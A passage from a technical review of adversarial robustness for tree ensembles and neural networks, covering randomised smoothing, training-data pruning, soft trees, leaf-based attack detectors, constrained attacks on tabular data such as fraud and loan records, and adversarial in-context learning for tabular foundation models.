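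L∞ training can still help against attacks measured in other norms. Any change with an L1 or L2 size of at most ε also has an L∞ size of at most ε, so a guarantee under L∞ covers the other two norms at the same ε. Chen and colleagues measured this effect on single trees. On the breast-cancer dataset, robust splits raised the average minimal distortion from 0.270 to 0.534 under L1 and from 0.209 to 0.504 under L2. On Ionosphere, the robust tree's average was 0.358 under all three norms, which means the smallest successful attacks changed only one feature.

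The protection may reduce accuracy more than necessary, though. In a 784-pixel image, changing every pixel by 0.3 gives a total change of 8.4 in L2 norm. Training for an L∞ budget of 0.3 guards against changes this large, even if the real attacker has an L2 budget of only 0.3.

Distance from a threshold offers no protection under L0, as the results of adversarial boosting suggested. Every split then has the worst possible robust score, so the algorithm cannot use the score to choose between splits.

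Splits that combine several features would cause a different difficulty. For a test such as w·x ≥ b, an L∞ attacker can move a point across if

|w·x − b| ≤ ε·Σ_j |w_j|.

The ambiguity set is still easy to find for one such split. But two splits can use the same features with different weights, so a change that moves an input across one may make the other harder to cross. Robust training of ordinary stumps is exact and fast because the attacker can treat each feature separately, which is no longer possible with these splits.

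## Which defences work on both kinds of model?

A defence is more likely to work on both trees and networks if it assumes little about the model. Randomised smoothing assumes the least, because it uses only the model's predictions. Other defences change the training data, train both kinds of model on the same objective with different algorithms, or leave the model unchanged and screen its inputs.

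### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing makes many noisy copies of an input, asks an existing model f to classify each one, and answers with the most common class:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + η) = c), where η ~ N(0, σ²I).

Every feature gets independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove a guarantee for the smoothed model g. With two classes, if f gives the right class on noisy copies with probability p > 1/2, no change with an L2 size below

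R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter g's answer. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25, a probability of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.32, and 0.99 gives 0.58.

In the proof, moving the input by δ moves the cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap, which limits how many votes can change. In the worst case for the defender, all the base model's wrong answers lie beyond a flat boundary, on the side the input moves towards. Even then, the right class keeps a probability of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which is above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is below R. The argument doesn't require f to have a gradient, so it holds for a forest as well as for a network.

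For the stump with its threshold at 0.5 and an input at 0.48, about 58% of the noisy copies stay below the threshold when σ = 0.1, so R is 0.02, exactly the distance to the threshold. Smoothing therefore adds nothing to a single stump. It helps when the wrong answers occupy a narrow box. If the only wrong answers near an input at 0.50 lie between 0.52 and 0.53, a change of 0.02 can make the original tree wrong, but only about 4% of noisy copies land in that box, so the smoothed tree is certified against changes of up to about 0.18. Smoothing should remove many of the glitches described earlier in the same way.

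### Why the base model has to tolerate noise

The certificate is only useful if p is high, and noise large enough to give a useful radius can sharply reduce an ordinary model's accuracy. On an image with 784 pixels, noise with σ = 0.25 puts almost every noisy copy far from the original, at an L2 distance of about 7. Clean training images don't include inputs like these, so Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images.

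Decision stumps also need training that accounts for the smoothing noise. In *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) trained stumps on a breast cancer dataset in three ways and smoothed them all with σ = 1. The stumps trained on clean data classified only 26.3% of test inputs correctly, even without an attack. Training on noisy samples raised this to 99.3%, and choosing thresholds and leaf values from the exact noise probabilities raised it to 100%. At an L2 radius of 0.5, the certified accuracies were 25.5%, 75.2% and 86.1%, respectively.

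Training with noise does not replace the vote, however. In Gerlach and colleagues' comparison, the noise-trained forests classified each input only once, which gives no smoothing certificate, and the forests' results were mixed.

Retraining is a drawback for anyone who already has a model in use. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) calls smoothing the state of the art for certified L2 robustness on images, and describes denoised smoothing as a way to avoid training from scratch. In denoised smoothing, a separate model removes the noise before the image reaches the classifier. This method could in principle also protect a boosted model that is already trained, but it would need a denoiser for that particular dataset.

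### Sampling for networks, exact sums for stumps

No one can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. They used a lower confidence limit for p, which kept the chance of a false certificate to at most 0.1%. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, their smoothed networks reached the following accuracies.

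| L2 radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

Certifying one image took 110 seconds. Sampling also limits the radius, because even a unanimous vote leaves some uncertainty about p. Certifying a radius of 4σ requires roughly 100,000 copies that all agree. Prediction alone takes only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but an attacker may be able to make the model abstain by bringing the vote close to a tie.

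Horváth and colleagues avoid sampling for stump ensembles by grouping the stumps by feature. The noise on each feature is independent, so the groups' outputs are independent too, and the algorithm can add them one at a time. Suppose three features each contribute one vote, and under noise these votes are correct with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. After the first two features, the probability of two correct votes is 0.72 and of exactly one is 0.26. The third feature brings the probability of a correct majority to 0.72 + 0.26 × 0.7 = 0.902. For real ensembles, the method rounds the leaf values to a grid, typically of 100 values, to keep the number of possible totals manageable.

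Certification took about 1.2 seconds in total for roughly 2,000 images and more than 500 stumps. On the MNIST digits 1 and 5, the average certified radius was 33% larger than with 100,000 samples, and the certificates had no chance of error. The table compares Horváth and colleagues' boosted stumps with a 2020 method that bounds the worst case directly.

| Dataset | L2 radius | Accuracy, ordinary stumps | Accuracy, smoothed | Certified, 2020 method | Certified, smoothed |
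|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.7 | 99.3% | 100.0% | 60.6% | 82.5% |
| diabetes | 0.05 | 74.7% | 79.9% | – | 71.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, shoes | 0.4 | 95.0% | 91.0% | 51.5% | 84.5% |
| MNIST, 1 against 5 | 0.8 | 99.1% | 99.2% | 63.4% | 96.3% |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 0.8 | 96.0% | 96.3% | 23.0% | 89.6% |

These gains come from both better training and a better certificate, so the table cannot show how much each contributed. The results also do not establish whether trees or networks benefit more from smoothing, because telling two digits apart is far easier than sorting photographs into 1,000 classes.

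The guarantee covers only the smoothed model, so a bank that certified a smoothed ensemble of stumps and then deployed the stumps without the noise would have no guarantee. In some of Horváth and colleagues' models, the smoothed and unsmoothed versions differ greatly because training put thresholds outside the range of the data. A threshold at 1.2 on a pixel between 0 and 1 has no effect on a clean image. When noise is added, a white pixel crosses the threshold more often than a black one, so the smoothed model can use it to tell them apart. One such ensemble had a certified accuracy of 87.3% at an L1 radius of 4.0, using uniform noise instead of normal noise.

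The exact calculation extends to a single deeper tree but not to an ensemble of deeper trees, because trees that share features do not have independent outputs. Horváth and colleagues consider this limitation unimportant, since an earlier study found tree ensembles much less robust than stumps under these norms. But that study measured the trees with an incomplete certificate, so part of the difference may come from loose bounds. Sampling still works for boosted trees as it does for a network. A tree's structure can also help under other norms. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) finds the exact worst L0 attack on a smoothed tree with yes-or-no features, if the tree uses each feature at most once.

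L2 certificates do not replace robust splits against an L∞ attacker. With d features, an L2 radius of R guarantees an L∞ radius of only R/√d. For a 784-pixel image, an L2 radius of 0.8 guarantees an L∞ radius of about 0.03, a tenth of the L∞ budget that robust trees withstood on the same digits. For tabular data with eight features, the radius shrinks by a factor of only 2.8.

### Removing training points that are too close

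Defences that change the training data should also work with any model. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2019) proposes adversarial pruning, which removes as few training points as possible so that any two remaining points of different classes are at least 2r apart. An ordinary algorithm then trains on the remaining points. With two classes, choosing which points to remove is the same matching problem that gives the limit on any model's robust accuracy. With three or more, the problem is NP-hard, but a fast approximation still separates the classes, though it removes more points than necessary.

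In the earlier example of eight points, pruning with r = 0.1 removes only point 5. Splitting on x₂ at 0.50 then separates the classes perfectly, with every point at least 0.2 away. Splitting on x₁ at 0.51 now separates them perfectly too, but one point is only 0.04 away. An ordinary tree scores the two splits equally and may choose the fragile split on x₁. Pruning guarantees that the classes are far apart when distance is measured over all features, but each split uses only one feature. The method suits nearest-neighbour classifiers better because they use the full distance. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) proves that it leads to optimal robustness for nearest-neighbour and kernel classifiers as the amount of data grows.

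Yang and colleagues tested forests with r = 0.3 on nine datasets. The last three columns give the average distortion that an attack needed, divided by the average for an ordinary forest, so a value above 1 is an improvement.

| Dataset | Training points kept | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Pruning | Robust splits | Retraining on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 93% | 84.5% | 84.0% | 1.04 | 1.12 | 1.07 |
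| cancer | 98% | 97.0% | 96.5% | 1.26 | 1.54 | 0.87 |
| covtype | 71% | 75.0% | 68.0% | 2.13 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| diabetes | 67% | 75.5% | 66.0% | 2.22 | 1.25 | 1.19 |
| T-shirts against shirts | 61% | 79.0% | 75.5% | 1.77 | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Dresses against sandals | 87% | 100.0% | 92.5% | 1.41 | 1.23 | 0.99 |
| fourclass | 68% | 98.0% | 66.5% | 3.59 | 1.92 | 1.03 |
| halfmoon | 57% | 93.0% | 75.5% | 1.82 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
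| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 86% | 97.0% | 94.5% | 1.26 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

Pruning produced more robust forests than robust splits did on seven datasets, but often with a large loss of accuracy. The largest gain in robustness, on fourclass, came with an accuracy loss of more than 30 percentage points. On diabetes, the pruned forest may mostly predict the larger class, which would make it robust but not very useful. With r = 0.1, the accuracy losses were smaller, but the forests became more robust on only four datasets. The paper does not list accuracy for the robust-split forests, so it is unclear which method offers the better balance of robustness and accuracy.

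The forest figures also come from an approximate attack, which can overstate robustness. The single-tree results are firmer evidence that pruning can help trees, because Yang and colleagues used an exact attack for them. Pruning increased the average distortion on all nine datasets, by factors of 1.19 to 4.51.

They did not test neural networks. Most work on removing training data for networks has a different purpose. *Efficient Adversarial Training With Data Pruning* (2022) selects points by their loss to speed up adversarial training, and reports that this also improved robustness on MNIST. *PUMA* (2024) studies whether to remove the hardest or the easiest images when adversarial training can already draw on a million generated images. Both keep adversarial training and change only its data.

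Pruning alone may not protect a network. In theory, classes that lie further apart allow more robust classifiers of any kind, as the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes, but a classifier's boundary can still pass close to the data even when there is room to place it further away. Yang and colleagues reduced 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7 to 25 features each, and pruning with r = 0.1 then removed only three of them. A network trained on the remaining 13,004 would be nearly the same as one trained on the full set.

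### One objective, two solvers

Training against a bound on the worst-case loss works for both trees and networks, but the algorithms differ. Andriushchenko and Hein lower the bound for trees by choosing splits and leaf values. Interval bounds for networks consist of sums, products and maxima, so they have a useful gradient with respect to every weight, and gradient descent can improve them directly.

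For a single linear unit with an L∞ budget, the interval bound on the margin is exact:

y·(w·x + b) − ε·Σ_j |w_j|.

If the weights are 2 and −1 and the attacker can change each input by up to 0.1, the attacker can lower the margin by 0.3. This reduction acts as a penalty during training, which shrinks any weight that adds more to the penalty than it gains in accuracy. In a deep network, the bounds are loose, so the penalty can be far too large. Cohen and colleagues cite a related method, based on relaxations, whose developers found that training often reduced many weights to exactly zero. Smoothing a network of the same design gave higher certified accuracy at all but the smallest radii.

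### Why networks cannot search their weights exhaustively

Robust splitting depends on trying every useful threshold, which is feasible because a tree has few distinct choices at each step. With 100 training points and 20 features, a single threshold can divide the points in at most 20 × 99 = 1,980 ways. Trying every useful weight in a network is impractical because a single unit can combine all 20 features, and a flat boundary in 20 dimensions can divide 100 points in more than 10²⁰ ways.

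After a split, a tree-learning algorithm can also work on the points on each side separately, at least when there is no attacker. In a network, the best value of one weight depends on nearly all the others, and changing it can alter the output for every input. Even for trees, *Learning Binary Decision Trees by Argmin Differentiation* (2020) reports that searching all the splits together by integer programming is limited to datasets with thousands of rows.

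A network can also use a threshold, by first replacing every pixel with 1 if its value is at least 0.5 and with 0 otherwise. On MNIST, this would protect most pixels for the same reason that thresholds near the middle protect a tree. It would help much less on features whose values cluster around the threshold. It would also cause gradient masking, because the network's input gradient would be zero.

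### Soft trees as a test case

If missing gradients were the only obstacle, adversarial training should work on trees that have them. A soft tree replaces each yes-or-no test with a smooth one. An input goes right with a probability such as

p(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−(w·x − b)/T)),

and the prediction averages the leaves by the probability of reaching them. A smaller T makes the split sharper. PGD can attack such a tree, and gradient descent can revise every split in every tree at once. NODE, a 2020 design that *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes, builds whole ensembles this way and can stack them in layers like a network.

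Most of these soft trees differ from the trees that banks and hospitals use, though. Their splits often combine several features, and every input contributes to all the branches. A developer who wants an ordinary tree has to convert the soft one. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) does this by keeping only the feature with the largest weight at each split, dividing the threshold by that weight, and giving each leaf a single answer.

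Hardening can change predictions even without an attacker. For example, suppose a split sends an input right if 0.6x₁ + 0.5x₂ ≥ 0.55. The input (0.4, 0.8) scores 0.64 and goes right. The hardened split keeps only x₁ and becomes x₁ ≥ 0.55/0.6, or about 0.92, so the same input goes left. Gradually sharpening the splits during training reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Learning Accurate Decision Trees with Bandit Feedback via Quantized Gradient Descent* (2021) warns that the final conversion still relies on heuristics and that the loss of accuracy "can be steep".

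Robustness can also disappear when a soft split is replaced with a hard one. Suppose the rest of an ensemble gives a positive input a score of +0.8, and a soft stump with a threshold of 0.50 and T = 0.05 adds between −1 and +1. An attacker moves the feature from 0.52 to 0.45. The soft stump then contributes about −0.46, so the total stays positive at +0.34. A hard stump contributes −1, which lowers the total to −0.2 and makes the prediction negative. A certificate or an attack result for the soft model therefore has to be checked again on the hard one.

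One way around this is to train with hard splits from the start. The 2021 paper on bandit feedback computes predictions with hard splits but updates the parameters using the slope of the smooth version, a trick known as the straight-through estimator. Training then minimizes the loss of the tree that the developer will deploy. An attacker could also use the smooth version's slope to decide how to change an input, so adversarial training could run on a hard tree much as it does on a network.

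It is still unclear whether this produces robust trees. *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) comes close to testing it by studying votes among differentiable trees. But each split in those trees weighs a random half of the features and passes the result through a smooth function, so their robustness would not show that an ordinary tree stays robust after hardening.

A decisive experiment would train soft trees adversarially, convert them to hard trees, and compare their exact robust accuracy with that of trees built with robust splits at the same budget. Soft trees remove two obstacles, the missing gradients and the frozen early trees. To separate the effects of removing each one, the experiment would also need a version that freezes each soft tree before adding the next, as boosting does.

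### Combining robust models

Robust models from any family can be combined by majority vote. If three models give the right answer with certified radii of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, their majority vote is certified up to 0.3, because at least two of them are guaranteed to stay correct within that radius. One of Horváth and colleagues' boosting methods uses this rule with weighted votes. Each member is a whole ensemble of smoothed stumps, and the training of each new member puts more emphasis on points that the current vote cannot certify. On the digits 1 and 5, this raised certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.8 from 91.6% to 96.3%, but on 2 and 6 it stayed at 89.6%.

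The benefit depends on whether the members fail on the same inputs. Suppose three models are each robust on 80% of test inputs. If their failures never overlap, their majority vote is robust on every input. If their failures are independent, the vote is robust on at least about 90%. If the failures always come in pairs, the vote is guaranteed to be robust on only 70%, less than any single member. The transfer attacks between XGBoost and TabPFNv2 caused about half the damage of direct ones, so combining a tree ensemble with a network would not make their failures independent.

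Voting and smoothing also work well together. Horváth and colleagues note that earlier studies of networks found ensembles particularly suitable as base models for smoothing. The average of several models tends to vary less from one noisy copy of the input to the next, which raises p and therefore the certified radius.

### Screening inputs for unusual leaves

A deployed model can also withhold its prediction when an input looks suspicious. Devos and colleagues built a detector on their idea that adversarial examples reach unusual combinations of leaves. It compares the leaves a new input reaches, called its output configuration, with those reached by correctly classified training examples of the same predicted class. The score is the number of trees in which the input and its closest match reach different leaves. In an ensemble of 50 trees, an input that shares 46 leaves with its closest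 match scores 4, and one that shares 30 scores 20.

The tests covered XGBoost models, ordinary forests and GROOT forests, with 500 adversarial examples of each size and usually 2,500 normal inputs. The detector was the best method overall and worked about equally well for small and large changes. Flagging uncertain predictions worked well for the smallest changes but much less reliably for larger ones, because an ensemble can assign very high confidence to a wrong answer. Computing the detector's score took less than a millisecond per input on average for every dataset.

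The comparison included ML-LOO, a detector from research on neural networks that sets each feature to zero in turn and measures how unevenly the prediction changes. It needs only predictions, so it runs on trees without modification. Its results varied widely and were consistently worse than those of the leaf-based score. It worked best on images and, with forests, very poorly on several other datasets. Most other network detectors cannot run on trees because they use gradients or the network's internal layers. Some of these compare an input's internal representation with those of its nearest neighbours, which is similar to comparing leaves.

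Choosing the alarm threshold is difficult. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of normal inputs. If one payment in 1,000 is an attack, 100,000 payments produce 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones.

A harder problem is an attacker who knows about the detector. Veritas generated the adversarial examples in these tests to fool the ensemble, not to avoid an alarm. Avoiding it would take only a small addition to Kantchelian and colleagues' integer program, which already has a 0-or-1 variable for every leaf. The attacker picks a training example of the target class and adds the constraint

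Σ_t (1 − l_{t,r(t)}) ≤ τ,

where r(t) is the leaf that the training example reaches in tree t, l_{t,r(t)} is 1 if the attacked input reaches it too, and τ is the largest score that raises no alarm. Trying every such example in the detector's reference set would give the smallest change that fools both the model and the detector, although this could take a long time on a large ensemble.

The constraint can force the attacker to change the input more. With τ = 0, the attacked input has to reach exactly the same leaves as a real training example of the wrong class, but such a strict limit would also reject many normal inputs. It would be fairer to judge the detector by how much it increases the minimal distortion at an acceptable rate of false alarms than by its success against attacks that ignore it. Devos and colleagues acknowledge that their method may inspire new attacks.

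## What changes when features have categories, costs and fixed rules?

A single budget ε for all features describes a small change to an image reasonably well, because every pixel has the same unit and range and an attacker can change one without changing the others. Tabular data mixes euros, counts and categories. Some features are calculated from others, and some are beyond an attacker's control. Giving every feature the same budget therefore allows changes that no attacker could make and rules out some that would be easy.

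### A payment that could not exist

Suppose a fraud detector uses five features, each scaled from 0 to 1, and the attacker has an L∞ budget of 0.05. Spending on a card over the last hour totals 1,200 euros, including the current payment of 100 euros. These amounts come from an example in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023).

| Feature | Range | Original | A change within the budget | What happens if the amount really falls |
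|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of this payment (€) | 0 to 2,000 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Spent in the last hour (€) | 0 to 10,000 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 1,150 |
| Payments in the last 24 hours | 0 to 100 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Card is a Visa | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Card is a Mastercard | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

No real payment could produce the values in the fourth column. Paying 50 euros less also lowers the hourly total by 50 euros, and a card cannot make half a payment or be 5% Mastercard. The budget also excludes the common trick of switching to another stolen card. With a new Mastercard, the payment count would drop to 1 and both card indicators would change by 1, which is twenty times the budget.

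Scaling only ties the budget to the largest value in the data, so it doesn't make the units comparable. If the table also contained one payment of 20,000 euros, a budget of 0.05 would allow a change of 1,000 euros instead of 100. Categories have no natural distance. With one 0-or-1 column per category, every switch has an L∞ size of 1, whether between two card networks or two countries.

### Rules in the integer program

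Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, describe four kinds of rule. Some features cannot change, each feature has a lowest and a highest value, each has a type (continuous, whole number or category), and arithmetic relationships link some features to others. If Ω stands for all the rules, the allowed changes are

Δ(x) = {δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ satisfies Ω}.

In one credit dataset, a loan must run for either 36 or 60 months, and a borrower cannot have more open accounts than total accounts.

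Kantchelian and colleagues' integer program for tree ensembles could include such rules as extra linear constraints. It would need a variable x_j for the value of each feature in a relationship. If p is 1 when x_j is below a threshold b, two inequalities connect the value to the test:

x_j ≤ b − τ + (1 − p) and x_j ≥ b − p,

where τ is a very small number and x_j lies between 0 and 1. The account rule is then a linear inequality between two such variables. The loan term is 36z + 60(1 − z), where z is 0 or 1. A feature that cannot change keeps its original value. If the solver finishes, it returns the smallest change that obeys the rules. A rule such as a = b/c is harder because it is not linear, although it becomes linear if c cannot change.

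### Penalties and repairs in gradient attacks

Gradient attacks on networks turn each rule into a penalty, which is zero if the rule holds and grows with the size of the violation:

- a ≤ b becomes max(0, a − b)
- a = b becomes |a − b|
- "A and B" becomes the sum of the two penalties
- "A or B" becomes the smaller of the two.

A loan of 40 months to someone with 12 open accounts out of 10 would have a penalty of min(4, 20) + max(0, 2) = 6. The attack subtracts the penalties from the loss and follows the gradient of the result:

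L′(x) = L(f(x), y) − Σ penalty(x, ω), summed over the rules ω in Ω.

An earlier attack of this kind, CPGD, had little success. Simonetto and colleagues' version, CAPGD, starts with large steps and halves their size when too few of them raise the loss. It starts from both the original input and a random point within the budget. After each step, it repairs broken equations by recalculating one side. In the fraud record, it would reset the hourly total to 1,150 euros whenever the amount fell to 50. Like PGD, it also projects the example back into the budget at each step. Repair and projection can undo each other, so a final check rejects any example that breaks a rule or exceeds the budget.

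Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first. If CAPGD fails on an input, CAA runs MOEVA, a genetic search for inputs that the model misclassifies, that stay close to the original and that break few rules.

### Fewer adversarial examples, or harder to find?

Simonetto and colleagues tested five networks on four datasets whose features are related to each other: 11,430 web addresses (14 relationships), 1.2 million loans (about ten), 91,713 intensive-care patients (30) and 198,128 records of network traffic (360). The attacker could move each input by at most 0.5 in L2 distance and changed only inputs from one critical class, such as phishing addresses. The table gives accuracy on that class, in percent, for two of the networks.

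| Dataset | Network | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | TabNet | 93.4 | 88.5 | 19.3 | 17.5 | 11.0 |
| Web addresses | STG | 93.3 | 93.3 | 72.6 | 58.2 | 58.0 |
| Loans | TabNet | 67.4 | 67.4 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Loans | STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| Intensive care | TabNet | 79.7 | 76.0 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 |
| Intensive care | STG | 77.6 | 77.5 | 65.1 | 68.8 | 63.8 |
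| Network traffic | TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Network traffic | STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |

On the network traffic data, CAPGD did not fool any of the five neural networks, while the genetic search fooled TabNet every time. The rules caused much of CAPGD's failure. When Simonetto and colleagues kept only the 34 rules that limit the number of bytes per packet, CAPGD lowered the accuracy of another network, VIME, from 95.1% to 0%. It failed again when they kept only the rule that requires two sums of packet counts to match across 90 features.

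Rules therefore remove some adversarial examples and make others harder to find, and a test may not distinguish the two effects. The RLN network kept 94.0% accuracy on the traffic data after 100 rounds of genetic search, but its accuracy fell to 24.1% after 200 rounds and to zero after 1,000. STG still had 95.3% accuracy after 1,000 rounds, but without a proof of its robustness, a better search might break it too.

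For tree ensembles, CAA consists of the genetic search alone. It lowered XGBoost's accuracy from 97.4% to 27.3% on the web addresses and from 97.3% to 76.3% on the traffic data. A random forest's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 52.7% on the web addresses and from 95.6% to 92.2% on the traffic data. Simonetto and colleagues did not run an integer program that included the rules, though one could have shown how many of the predictions that survived the search were safe.

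### TabularBench

In *TabularBench* (2024), Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy used CAA to compare more than 200 trained networks. They added a malware dataset with 24,222 features and tried six ways of generating extra training rows, but did not include tree ensembles.

One study tested each network against attacks that obeyed the relationships between features and attacks that ignored them. After ordinary training, a network's robustness to one kind of attack did not predict its robustness to the other. After adversarial training with extra rows of data, the two were linearly related for three of the five network designs. A ranking based on attacks that ignore these relationships can therefore be wrong.

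Simonetto and colleagues also conclude that evaluations ignoring the rules overestimate robustness. This is surprising, because rules can only reduce the attacker's options. The likely explanation is that attacks ignoring the rules produce many invalid records, which make the model look more robust than it is if the evaluation counts them as failed attacks.

No method of generating extra rows was best in all 20 combinations of network and dataset. The simplest, Cutmix, makes a new row by mixing half the features of two rows from the same class, and it was best in seven. Adversarial training without extra rows was best in only four.

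Someone has to write the rules before any of these tests can be run. Djilani and colleagues describe an attack called CaFA that extracts rules from the data automatically, but they could not use it on their datasets because there were too many rules.

### Robust splits with prices

Some changes are possible but expensive. For a spammer, registering a new domain costs less than renting a new server. Removing a signature from malware is easier than adding one from Microsoft. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, adapt robust splits to such differences. (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, who introduced robust splits, are a different group.)

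An expert assigns the cost of raising each feature to one of four categories, from negligible to high, and does the same for lowering it. Each category has a maximum change, so feature j can move anywhere in the interval

[x_j − l_j, x_j + h_j].

If an attacker can raise feature j by up to h_j and lower it by up to l_j, they can move points between b − h_j and b + l_j across a threshold b. For example, if the feature can rise by 0.2 but fall by only 0.02, points between 0.30 and 0.52 can cross a threshold at 0.50.

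Giving features different budgets can reverse the choice of split. In the earlier example with eight training points, equal budgets of 0.1 favoured the split on x₂. Suppose instead that x₁ is hard to change and can move by only 0.02, while x₂ is easy to change and can move by 0.25. With both thresholds at 0.50, all eight points are safe on x₁, but only five are safe on x₂.

Chen, Wang and colleagues also replace the four-case approximation that robust splits use for boosting. Their algorithm takes the points within reach one at a time and puts each on the side that makes the split worse. It would find the worst attack in the earlier example, which the four cases missed, by dividing the eight positive points evenly. On four benchmark datasets, the new algorithm found a more harmful arrangement than the four cases did for 88% to almost 100% of candidate splits.

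With equal L∞ budgets, the new algorithm increased the average minimal distortion of boosted trees by 6% to 42% over the four-case method. This comparison favours the new algorithm because Chen, Wang and colleagues tuned the training budget only for their own models. On ijcnn1, one of their forests rarely predicted the smaller class and was 92% accurate, while always predicting the larger class would give 90.5%.

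The main test of costs used links posted on Twitter, with 25 features that describe things like the number of servers and countries a link passes through. To measure robustness, they gave Kantchelian and colleagues' integer program a new objective:

minimise Σ_j w_j·|x′_j − x_j|,

with separate weights for raising and lowering each feature. If a low-cost feature can move twice as far as a medium-cost one during training, its weight is half as large.

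Of 19 models trained with different cost settings, the best was 10.6 times as costly to evade as an ordinary model. Allowing larger changes during training generally reduced accuracy but did not always make the model more robust. The weights used to measure evasion cost come from the same cost categories as the training budgets, so the results depend on how well the expert judged the costs.

Robust splitting can easily handle different perturbation budgets for different features, as GROOT does, but relationships between features are harder to include. The attacker simulated during training could still lower a payment's amount while raising the hourly total that includes it.

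### Attacking the payment instead of the features

Melo and colleagues avoid impossible records by changing only what a fraudster controls and then updating everything that depends on it. They interviewed fraud experts to set a cost for each change.

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network details, such as the IP address | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time of payment, by up to a week | up to 18 |
| Amount, from 2% to five times the original | up to 26 |
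| New card number, same card details | 33 |
| Completely different card | 49 |

Some features can be updated exactly, such as the hourly total in the fraud record. Changing the time of a payment is harder because it alters which other payments fall into the same hour or day. For features based on many payments, such as a shop's monthly sales, Melo and colleagues look up the average value at the new time. For features based on only a few payments, they train separate models to predict the new value, and they discard the features these models predict poorly.

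The data contained about 34 million online card payments, 1.2% of them fraudulent, and experts had designed about 250 computed features. Melo and colleagues trained boosted trees with LightGBM, attacked 5% of the frauds in the training set, and continued boosting with the attacked versions in place of the originals. They then attacked the updated model and repeated the process. At each step, the attack tried every available change and kept the one that helped most, within a limit on total cost.

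This is adversarial boosting with a more realistic attacker, and it worked well here. Each model's score measures how well it separated fraud from legitimate payments at false-alarm rates of up to 1%. Moderate attacks lowered the ordinary model's score by about 30%, and the strongest attacks reduced it to the level of random guessing. The robust models avoided these losses but scored 4% to 7% lower than the ordinary model when there was no attack.

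The cost limit used in training also affected robustness. A model trained with a limit of 30, too low to allow any change of card, did better against small attacks than models trained with higher limits, but training with larger changes protected against a wider range of attacks. Which model looks best therefore depends on whether the test includes card changes.

Melo and colleagues did not compare their method with robust splits. Switching cards can change many computed features at once by large amounts. Robust splits with small budgets would not prepare a model for this, while budgets large enough to cover it might leave few useful splits. Their robust models faced the same kind of attack in testing as in training, so a better search for attacks might do more damage. The results also come from a single private dataset.

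### Hardening the examples instead of the weights

The labelled rows that a tabular foundation model takes as input, called its context, allow another kind of defence. Djilani and colleagues (2025) make the model more robust by changing these rows and leaving its weights alone. They call this adversarial in-context learning:

1. Divide the context into five parts.
2. Attack rows in one part, using the other four as the model's context.
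3. Replace those rows with the attacked versions, keeping their correct labels.
4. Do the same for the other parts, then repeat with new divisions for up to 20 rounds.

Every attack starts from the original row, so the changes never build up beyond the training budget of 0.3. Attacked rows replace the originals, so the class balance does not shift as it did with adversarial boosting on the income data.

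The table compares this defence with fine-tuning, which updates the weights on attacked examples. Both used CAA in training. The figures are percentage accuracy on the critical class under CAA with a budget of 0.5.

| Dataset | Model | No defence | Fine-tuned weights | Attacked context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | TabPFNv2 | 9.0 | 12.0 | 41.2 |
| Loans | TabICL | 10.2 | 20.4 | 39.6 |
| Web addresses | TabPFNv2 | 25.2 | 31.2 | 69.4 |
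| Web addresses | TabICL | 20.2 | 22.6 | 75.6 |
| Intensive care | TabPFNv2 | 30.8 | 31.1 | 51.5 |
| Intensive care | TabICL | 30.5 | 32.2 | 54.7 |

Changing the context worked much better than fine-tuning in every case, and it lowered overall accuracy without an attack by at most about two percentage points. The best adversarially trained conventional networks still scored higher on all three datasets.

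The attack used for hardening made a large difference. When Djilani and colleagues hardened TabPFNv2's context for the web addresses with CAPGD alone, the model's accuracy under CAPGD was 94.7%, close to the 96.1% of the version hardened with CAA. Under CAA, its accuracy was only 25.9%, about the same as with no defence. Even the figures in the table may be too high, because they come from attacks that used only 100 rounds of genetic search. On the undefended models, increasing the search from 50 to 200 rounds more than halved accuracy on the web addresses.

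A similar defence for tree ensembles would have to grow new trees after each replacement and could cycle like the stump that switched between features A and C.

### Does robustness to unrealistic changes help?

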